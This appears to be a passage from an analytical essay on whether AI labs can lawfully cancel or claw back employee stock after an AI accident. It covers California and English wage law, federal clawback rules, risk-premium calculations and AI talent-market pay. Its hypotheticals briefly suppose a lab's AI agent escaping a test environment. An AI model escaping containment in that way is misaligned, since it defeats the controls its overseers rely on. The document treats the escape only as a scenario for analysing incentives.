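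In July 1986 Neiman Marcus began charging its California sales staff for the commissions it had paid on unidentified returns. It divided the cost among everyone in a group of neighbouring departments, according to the hours they worked. The company expected to save about $650,000 a year nationwide, and believed most of the problem came from staff who deliberately ignored its sales procedures. Hudgins had signed a document explaining the policy.

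The California Court of Appeal held that Neiman Marcus's policy broke section 221. A conscientious seller earned the commission by completing the paperwork and handing over the goods, and the store then took part of it to cover losses that other people had caused. The court called this "punishing all employees for the sins of a few". The deduction was unlawful even though Neiman Marcus described it as a step in calculating the commission and its employees had consented to it.

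The court suggested that the store could train and supervise its staff better, investigate suspects, insist on receipts, or openly lower its commission rates. The store might even have been able to charge individuals for losses they caused through dishonesty or gross negligence, although state guidance warned that employers made such deductions at their own risk.

Under a team-wide cut, C would lose pay because of what A and B did, which would put C in much the same position as Hudgins. But Hudgins had already earned the commissions, while C's stock has not vested.

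### A bonus that depended on the store's losses

Ralphs, a supermarket chain, paid some employees a bonus on top of their regular wages. The bonus ranged from nothing to 150% of a target amount, depending on how the store's earnings compared with a target. Ralphs calculated those earnings after subtracting the costs of cash shortages, damaged goods, workers' compensation and claims by outsiders. Eddy Prachasaisoradej, a produce manager, argued that this made employees pay for losses they had not caused.

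In *Prachasaisoradej v. Ralphs* (2007), the California Supreme Court narrowly rejected the employee's argument. Ralphs had promised its staff a share of whatever profit remained after expenses, so they never had a right to a larger bonus from which the company could deduct anything. Neiman Marcus, by contrast, had promised each seller a commission on that person's own sales.

The court also thought that excluding these losses from the formula would achieve little. Suppose a store makes $100,000 after subtracting $10,000 of such losses and shares 10% of that profit, or $10,000. If the law made Ralphs ignore the losses, the profit would be $110,000, and Ralphs could still pay $10,000 by lowering the share to about 9.09%.

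Justice Werdegar dissented, arguing that bonuses fell whenever the store's workers' compensation costs rose, which was at least an indirect deduction from pay. She asked whether an employer could now offer $15 an hour minus $3 for each compensation claim the employee filed. The majority answered that it could not, because that employer has promised $15 and announcing the deduction in advance doesn't make it lawful.

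This answer is worrying for a lab that promises E, in its award terms, $2 million of stock less 25% if there is an accident. But the California Supreme Court also accepted that final pay may depend on events after the work is done. It cited a case about newspaper telemarketers who earned their commission only if the customer kept the subscription for 28 days. By analogy, a lab could say that its staff earn part of an award only if its agents cause no serious harm during the vesting period.

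### A stockbroker who resigned before his shares vested

David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5% of his 1995 pay as restricted stock, priced 25% below market. Under his employer's plan, the shares vested after two years. If he resigned or the company dismissed him for cause before then, he would lose both the shares and the pay he had given up for them. He resigned in March 1996 and forfeited 82 shares. He accepted losing the shares but sued to recover the pay.

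The California Supreme Court held in *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009) that Citigroup owed Schachter nothing for the restricted stock he forfeited when he left the company. The stock was a wage, but he had not earned full ownership of it because he left before the required two years were up. He also wasn't entitled to a partial share for the months he had worked. The court contrasted the stock, which was meant to encourage employees to stay, with vacation pay, which they earn day by day for past work.

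*Schachter* is good authority for malus because it lets an employer cancel stock when the employee fails to meet a condition for earning it. But Schachter controlled whether he met the condition. The California Supreme Court stressed that his actions, "not the company's", had caused the loss. If the company had dismissed him without cause, the plan would have refunded the pay he gave up. The court said this refund was consistent with the principle that one party to a contract may not prevent the other from completing it.

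E could use that principle against a lab. Suppose E works the full four years and then loses stock because the lab's agent escaped from a test the lab chose to run. E could argue that E did everything possible to earn the award and that the lab is at least partly responsible for the unmet condition. The lab would reply that the accident did not stop E from working, and that the contract always made the award depend on both four years of work and the absence of such an accident. No California appellate court appears to have decided which argument is right.

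### Wording the award

Suppose the lab wants a quarter of E's 24,100 stock units to depend on its safety record. It could word the award in either of these ways:

- E receives 24,100 units after four years, minus 25% if the lab's agents do more than $100 million of harm.
- E receives 18,075 units after four years, plus another 6,025 if the lab's agents have done no more than $100 million of harm.

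E gets the same number of units under either version. The first resembles the forbidden wage of $15 minus $3, while the second is closer to the Ralphs bonus, because the lab never promises the last 6,025 units unconditionally. A court might still ignore the difference. In a 1979 case, a petrol-station manager's employer subtracted shortages from her sales-based pay and called the remainder a bonus, but the court treated the subtraction as an unlawful deduction. Dixon and Kimberlin conclude in *Prachasaisoradej v. Ralphs Grocery Company* that the law is unclear on plans between the older cases and the Ralphs bonus.

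How the size of the cut is set may matter too. The California Supreme Court, when it distinguished the earlier cases, noted that those employers had charged their losses to individuals dollar for dollar. A fixed cut of 25% looks less like insurance for the lab than a cut that grows with the damage does.

Putting the condition in new awards is also safer. *Schachter* confirms that an employer can generally change the terms of employment for the future, and that employees who stay accept the change. But the change must not break an existing contract, and E's contract makes the 24,100 units depend only on service.

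### What the lab could take from B and E

The table assumes that B was negligent but not grossly negligent, and that the lab's terms were in place before the accident.

| Method | B | E |
|---|---|---|
| Malus on unvested units | Probably lawful if vesting depended on the condition from the start | Probably lawful on the same terms, but easier to challenge |
| Clawback of vested shares | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |
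| Smaller bonus pool because profit fell | Lawful if the plan works like Ralphs's | Lawful if the plan works like Ralphs's |

*Schachter* supports malus on unvested units, though there is doubt about conditions that employees can't control. B has less reason than E to complain about such a condition, since B's mistake may have helped the agent escape.

Clawback is much riskier. Once B's units vest, B has met the conditions and owns the shares, so taking them back looks like recovering paid wages, which section 221 forbids. The award could say that B doesn't earn the shares until three more years pass without an accident. Schachter could vote his shares and receive dividends before he had earned them, so having those rights wouldn't by itself mean that B had earned the shares. But if B can sell the shares and keep the money, a court would probably find it hard to accept that B hasn't earned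 them. The lab would be safer delaying vesting by three years and relying on malus.

Wage law also limits how the lab can collect the money. In the California Court of Appeal's *Sciborski v. Pacific Bell Directory* (2012), an employer had deducted about $19,000 from a saleswoman's wages to recover a $36,000 commission. A jury found that the deductions violated section 221 and awarded her $36,000 in lost earnings. The California Court of Appeal noted in *Hudgins* that an employer also can't subtract a debt from a departing employee's final wages. If B leaves owing the lab money, the lab would have to sue for it.

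Stock options may have less protection than stock units. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), a federal appeals court held that options were not wages under section 221, and that IBM could seek to recover the option profits of an employee who had joined a competitor. The ruling would help a lab whose staff hold mostly options. But federal rulings on California law don't bind the state's courts, and *Schachter* later treated restricted stock as a wage.

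Shrinking the bonus pool raises the fewest legal problems. Suppose a lab shares 10% of its annual profit equally among its 5,000 employees. If it pays $500 million to victims of an accident, the pool shrinks by $50 million, and B and E each receive $10,000 less. Nobody has to repay anything, and the plan treats the payment as an ordinary expense. But losing $10,000 deters carelessness less than losing $500,000 of stock would.

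### California's ban on "stay-or-pay" contracts

California's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) adds another obstacle to no-fault forfeiture in employment contracts made since 1 January 2026. It bans terms that make workers repay a debt if their employment ends, let the employer start or resume collecting a debt at that point, or charge workers a penalty or fee for leaving. A worker can sue for actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

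Mayer Brown (2026) describes the law as a ban on most employment-related repayment and exit-fee terms, but all three bans depend on employment ending. A clawback that applies after $100 million of harm, whether or not the employee stays, therefore doesn't appear to fall within the wording. It would still have to satisfy section 221.

The law may be a greater problem for some fault-based triggers. Suppose a contract requires anyone dismissed for disabling a safety control to return the shares that vested in the previous year. If the lab dismissed employee A under that term, A would owe it property because A's employment had ended, and AB 692 has no general exception for misconduct, only one for some payments made at the start of a job, under strict conditions. The lab could avoid this by making repayment depend on the misconduct itself, whether or not it dismissed A. If employee B may repay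 in instalments over five years but owes the whole balance on leaving, the term probably breaks the second ban.

Ordinary forfeiture of unvested stock is probably safe. A&O Shearman's *AB 692* notes that the law doesn't expressly prohibit it and California courts treat unvested awards as unearned. The firm sees more risk in making employees forfeit vested pay because they leave, and in clawbacks that depend on what they do afterwards. It also warns that amending an older contract may create a new agreement, so a lab that added a forfeiture trigger to a 2024 award could bring that award under the law.

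Other advisers are less sure about stock. Proskauer's *New Restrictions on California's Stay-or-Pay Provisions Require Employers to Review Repayment Agreements* (2026) treats how far the law covers equity awards with forfeiture or clawback terms as an open question. Bernstein (2026), in *New California Law Affects Payments to Executives That Are Subject to Repayment*, warns that the law could invalidate any repayable award to an executive that doesn't fit an exception. The law's text doesn't seem to go that far unless repayment depends on the executive's departure.

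### When federal law requires recovery

Rule 10D-1 makes no exception for state wage laws, so it may seem to conflict with section 221. SEC commissioner Peirce (2022) criticised the rule's narrow exceptions and would have let boards decide when recovery was worthwhile, subject to directors' duties under state law.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. If excess pay belongs to the company, as the SEC argues, the head of research in the earlier example never earned the extra $0.3 million. The Ralphs decision gives this view some support, because the lab promised a bonus based on actual revenue.

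If a court found a conflict, federal law would normally prevail. Section 2802 could create a similar conflict, since an executive might ask the lab to reimburse the repayment as a loss from doing the job, and Rule 10D-1 forbids that reimbursement. Cooley's *New California Law Restricts Ability to Compel Repayments From Employees Upon Termination* (2025) also lists AB 692's effect on federal clawbacks as an open question. But AB 692 probably doesn't apply, because an executive owes the excess under Rule 10D-1 whether or not they leave.

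A lab that claws back vested shares under its own safety trigger, for example after an AI agent escapes, cannot claim that federal Rule 10D-1 required it to.

### Staff in London

English law gives the contract more weight. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer may deduct money from wages if a written contract term allows it or the worker has agreed in writing. The agreement must come before the event that leads to the deduction, so a lab could not ask E to consent after the accident. The Act even lets shops deduct cash shortages from workers' pay, normally up to a tenth of the gross pay due on a payday. Its definition of wages leaves out most benefits in kind, so it probably doesn't cover stock units, and their forfeiture would then depend mainly on the award terms.

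English courts refuse to enforce penalty clauses. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court defined a penalty as a clause that imposes a burden on someone who breaks a contract, out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. The rule applies only to the consequences of a breach, so E, who has broken no term of the contract, couldn't use it against a no-fault trigger. B might be able to, because careless work can breach an employee's duty to take reasonable care. B could then argue that losing $2 million for one wrong setting was out of all proportion, and the lab would answer that it had a legitimate interest in preventing a $500 million accident.

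## Effects on recruiting and retention

Even if a trigger is lawful, employees who dislike it can ask for more money or work somewhere else. How much more they ask for depends on how likely they are to lose the stock and how much else they own.

### What an employee would pay to remove the threat

Suppose an engineer has $2 million of unvested stock and $1 million of other wealth. Under a no-fault trigger, she faces a 2% chance this year of losing all the stock, an expected loss of $40,000. She would probably pay more than that to avoid the risk, because an accident would leave her with only a third of her wealth. The extra amount she would pay is the risk premium.

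Economists often represent dislike of risk with logarithmic utility. A person's satisfaction then grows with the natural logarithm (ln) of their wealth, so a 10% loss hurts equally whether they are rich or poor. The calculation has three steps:

1. With the trigger, her average satisfaction is 0.98 × ln(3,000,000) + 0.02 × ln(1,000,000), or about 14.892.
2. A certain wealth of about $2,934,800 would give her the same satisfaction.
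3. She would therefore pay up to $3,000,000 − $2,934,800 = $65,200 to remove the risk.

Of this, $40,000 is the expected loss and $25,200 is the risk premium.

Under a fault-based trigger, a careful engineer loses her stock only if investigators wrongly blame her for an accident. If the chance of an accident is 2% and investigators wrongly blame her after 5% of accidents, her chance of losing the stock is 0.1%, and she would pay only about $3,300 to remove that risk. If they wrongly blamed her after 10% of accidents, she would pay about $6,600.

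The price also depends on what else she owns:

| Other wealth | No-fault trigger (2% chance) | Fault-based trigger (0.1% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $124,100 | $6,400 |
| $1 million | $65,200 | $3,300 |
| $10 million | $43,700 | $2,200 |

An engineer with only $100,000 outside the lab could lose about 95% of her wealth, so most of what she would pay to avoid forfeiture is risk premium. With $10 million outside the lab, she would pay little more than the expected loss. Engineers would also pay much less per dollar at risk to avoid a smaller forfeiture. If the engineer with $1 million outside the lab could lose only a quarter of her stock, she would pay about $10,900, of which $900 is risk premium.

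A raise of about $64,100 a year would compensate the engineer for the full no-fault trigger. This is slightly less than $65,200 because she would still have the raise after an accident. The lab would keep cancelled stock worth $40,000 a year on average, so its net cost would be about $24,100 a year per engineer, ignoring tax.

Logarithmic utility may overstate how much people dislike risk. Erkens and colleagues cite research suggesting that risk aversion is generally very low, and they leave risk aversion out of their predictions about chief executives. Someone indifferent to risk would ask for only the $40,000. But an engineer with two-thirds of her wealth in one company's unvested stock has more reason than most people to worry about risk.

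### Whether executives receive more pay

If executives demand higher pay in return for accepting clawbacks, their pay should rise after companies adopt them. Studies differ on whether it does. Chen and colleagues found that chief executives earned more at companies with clawbacks, but their pay also depended more on performance. Performance pay is riskier than salary, which could explain some of the higher pay. *Valuation Consequences of Clawback Provisions* found no evidence that chief executives' pay rose after adoption.

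Erkens and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other differences, companies with strong clawbacks had a relative fall of 17.5% in total pay and 23.9% in incentive pay, although pay still rose in absolute terms. If the relative fall occurred because these companies had also made errors less likely, a lab could benefit in the same way. Reducing the chance of an accident from 2% to 1% would cut the engineer's price from $65,200 to $32,800.

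The same study found that at companies with strong clawbacks, the share of chief executives leaving each year fell from 12.0% to 8.1%. At companies with weak ones, it hardly changed, from 10.5% to 10.1%. Companies often replace their chief executive after a restatement, and Erkens and colleagues attribute the fall to fewer restatements. A drop in dismissals could easily hide a smaller rise in resignations, so the fall doesn't show that executives were happy to stay.

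The SEC's no-fault rule is a test of what happens when every listed company must have a clawback. University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025) describes a working paper by Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger. Using data from 2019 to 2024, they compared companies that had to adopt a clawback under the rule with companies that already had one. They found no increase in chief executives' pay and no shift away from performance pay, but companies hired more accountants and paid higher audit fees. Schonberger had expected boards to protect their executives, as they often did after an earlier rule on disclosing pay ratios. Dambra told the University at Buffalo (2025) that some companies had tied more of their chief executive's pay to measures subject to clawback.

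An executive can't avoid a universal rule by moving to another listed company, which may be why boards didn't have to pay more. But the risk of losing pay was also small. Only a handful of companies had reported recovering pay under the rule, including Macy's, which took back $600,000 in April 2025. The comparison could also have missed a pay increase if the newly covered companies raised pay and others competing for the same executives did the same.

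The rule also takes back only money that executives would not have received if the accounts had been correct. An engineer under a no-fault safety trigger could lose stock she had expected to keep, so she would have more reason than those executives to ask for compensation.

### Why Britain shortened bonus deferral

British regulators have relaxed pay rules partly to help banks compete for staff. In October 2025 the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority reduced the minimum deferral period for bonuses. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) set it at four years for all the bankers covered. According to a PRA announcement, some senior managers had previously waited seven years, then another six to twelve months before they could sell shares.

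The regulators also reduced the share of large bonuses that banks must defer. A bank previously had to defer at least 60% of a £1 million bonus, or £600,000. It now has to defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, or £468,000 in total.

MLex's *UK bankers to access bonuses more quickly under new rules* (2025) reported that Sam Woods, who heads the PRA, said the changes showed the regulator's commitment to "boosting UK competitiveness". The regulators expected shorter deferral to help banks attract and keep talent, and noted that most countries with such rules had shorter deferral periods than Britain. The banks that responded agreed, though they had an interest in looser rules.

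About 70% of the bad outcomes the PRA analysed came to light within four years of the decision, but fewer than half did so within three. It therefore rejected requests for a three-year minimum deferral period. The regulators decided they could hold bankers' money for less time without weakening the triggers. The PRA still expects banks to freeze vesting during an investigation, and banks must now consider cutting pay further up the management chain after a bad outcome.

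A lab that lengthened vesting from four years to seven would have more stock left to cancel if harm appeared late, but applicants would value each unit less. Nobody knows whether harm from AI systems emerges as slowly as harm from bad loans.

### The market for AI researchers in 2026

Labs can probably afford to compensate their staff. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put Anthropic's staff costs above $100,000 per person per month. At that rate, the $64,100 raise would increase the annual cost of employing someone by less than three weeks' spending.

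OpenAI's British subsidiary paid its 110 staff an average of about $3.1 million each in 2025, up from $1.47 million the year before, according to Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). The average includes sales and policy staff, who presumably earn much less than leading researchers. About two-thirds of the pay was stock. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026) notes that the stock figure is an accounting cost, and that employees can sell their shares only in occasional special sales because OpenAI is not listed. An OpenAI engineer may be a millionaire on paper but have little to live on if she loses her job and her shares fall, so a threat to her unvested stock would frighten her more than her total wealth suggests.

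Few people can replace a top researcher. In Lee's *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, the recruiter Aaron Sines estimates that only 1,000 to 2,000 people worldwide can build and deploy a large foundation model. Meta reportedly offered Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's foundation-model team, more than $200 million over several years. He accepted, and several colleagues from his team of 50 to 60 followed him. OpenAI responded to Meta's recruiting with counter-offers and a review of its own pay.

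The most famous figure from this contest, a $100 million signing bonus, is disputed. Altman said Meta was offering such sums, but Ning (2026) reports in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that a Meta spokesman denied anyone had received one. Even without that figure, compensating the best-paid researchers would be expensive, because the amount calculated earlier scales with wealth. Someone with $50 million of unvested stock and $25 million of other wealth would pay about $1.6 million a year to remove a 2% risk of losing the stock.

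Researchers also move often. Ning cites a count by the firm People in AI in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and their median tenure was 0.8 years. That short tenure is weak evidence that people leave quickly, because if a lab grows by 150% in a year, at least 60% of its staff have been there for less than a year even if nobody has left.

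New employees at Anthropic wait six months for their first stock to vest, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Rao, the finance chief, had to wait a year under his 2024 grant, but executives often get different terms, so this doesn't show that Anthropic has shortened the wait. Early vesting attracts recruits but leaves a lab with less stock to cancel after an accident.

### One lab or every lab

If only one lab adopts the no-fault trigger, a rival can offer the engineer the same salary and stock without it. To her, the rival's offer is worth about $65,200 a year more. The lab can raise her pay, weaken the trigger or accept that some people will leave. Losing them could cost the lab far more than the raise, especially if they take colleagues with them.

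A no-fault trigger could also make it harder to keep people after an accident. A rival hiring this engineer would usually have to replace her $2 million in unvested stock, but not if the lab had already cancelled it. The lab could lose the engineers who best understand the failure while it is still trying to fix it. A 25% cut would leave her $1.5 million as a reason to stay, and a fault-based trigger would normally let a careful engineer keep all her stock.

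An industry-wide rule would stop rivals from competing by offering stock without a forfeiture trigger. Labs would then need to raise pay only enough to stop people from leaving the industry or choosing another career. Labs probably couldn't agree on such terms privately, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between employers on pay. The rule would have to come from a legislature or regulator.

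A rule requiring the trigger would also need to cover all the labs that compete for the same employees. If it were enforced through stock exchanges, like Rule 10D-1, it would bind Anthropic, Google and Meta but not OpenAI, whose chief executive said in September that the company would not list its shares in 2026. OpenAI could then recruit from the others by offering stock without the trigger.

A US rule would not cover foreign labs, and Chinese companies are bidding hard for researchers. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes a researcher whose pay rose from 1 million to 3 million yuan when he changed jobs. That is still far below the average at OpenAI's London office, and emigrating is a much bigger step than joining another lab in San Francisco. Labs would probably lose more staff through a gap in the US rule than to Chinese competitors.

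Under a universal no-fault rule, safer labs would have a recruiting advantage. The engineer would value an offer from a lab with a 1% annual risk of an accident about $32,400 more than the same offer from a lab with a 2% risk. That would give labs another financial reason to prevent accidents, if applicants could tell which labs were safer.

### Which employees would leave

If the lab gives every engineer who holds $2 million of unvested stock the same $64,100 raise to offset the risk of forfeiture, the raise will be more than enough for someone with $10 million of other wealth but too little for someone with $100,000. The lab would tend to keep people who are already rich and lose newcomers and people who particularly dislike risk. If people who are cautious about money are often cautious about dangerous models too, the lab would lose people it needs.

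Beliefs about safety matter even more. An engineer who thinks the annual chance of an accident is 1% would pay $32,800 to remove the threat of forfeiture, while one who thinks it is 5% would pay about $160,300. The raise would satisfy only the first engineer, who may be right to trust the lab or may not have looked closely. C, who has seen that the test environment is not secure, might have a more accurate estimate and a stronger reason to leave.

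A fault-based trigger should do better than a no-fault trigger at keeping careful people. If investigators caught 60% of careless engineers after an accident, a careless engineer would face a 1.2% chance of losing her stock. She would pay about $39,300 to remove the threat, compared with $3,300 for a careful colleague. Applicants who knew they were careless would therefore have a reason to go elsewhere. This advantage disappears if employees think the lab uses findings of fault against people who raise concerns.

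Employees can also avoid a trigger without leaving the lab. If a no-fault trigger applies only to the team that runs a test, a member of that team can escape it by moving to an unrelated product. People would avoid jobs such as testing dangerous models, securing test environments and responding to incidents, all of which become more dangerous when good people refuse to do them. A fault-based trigger could have a similar but milder effect, since investigators are more likely to examine the work of people close to an accident.

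A lab could pay a supplement for these jobs. At $64,100 per person, the supplement would cost $641,000 a year for a team of ten, which is small compared with a $500 million accident. Applying the no-fault trigger to the whole company would remove the incentive to change teams, but E could then lose stock too. A lab could also limit the no-fault trigger to executives and use a fault-based one for engineers, though some engineers might then refuse promotion.

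### OpenAI's power over vested equity

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to accept nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or risk losing all their vested equity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, The Hindu reported. He said that the company had never used it to take anyone's vested stock, that he had not known about it and that OpenAI was correcting the paperwork. He said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company.

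The dispute suggests that a clause can damage trust even if the company never uses it, particularly when its purpose is to keep people quiet. This is despite the utility calculation, which implies that an unused clause should do employees almost no harm. A safety trigger would have a better purpose, but employees would probably be suspicious of one that was hidden in exit documents or let the board decide the amount.

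We can't tell from the dispute how many people such a clause drives away. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned that month, but he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and didn't complain about his equity. He then took a similar job at Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, inferred that a lab's commitment to safety might help it recruit, and that engineers might avoid reckless companies for fear of being blamed for harmful AI.

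If Lazzaro is right, a trigger could attract some people by showing that a lab's leaders are willing to risk their own stock. One researcher's move is weak evidence for this, and the same fear of blame could turn engineers against a trigger that applied to them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, because he thought AI could kill everyone. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity was due to vest and so no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the stock may have made his warning more credible.

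Coxon lost his stock because he resigned before it vested, so his case involves neither a fault-based nor a no-fault safety trigger. It does show that unvested stock cannot keep everyone from leaving. If people who think the danger is extreme will give up stock to leave, threatening to take it away is unlikely to change their behaviour much.

His finances may have made the decision easier, because he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. In the utility calculation, losing unvested stock matters less to an engineer with more wealth outside the lab. A lab that recruits from rivals will employ many people in this position, and its forfeiture trigger will influence them less than it influences someone in a first job.

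Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably vested their stock. People who share Coxon's fears but stay until their stock vests rarely make the news, so his case can't show how common it is to leave before vesting or to wait. Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of a particular failure. He said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.
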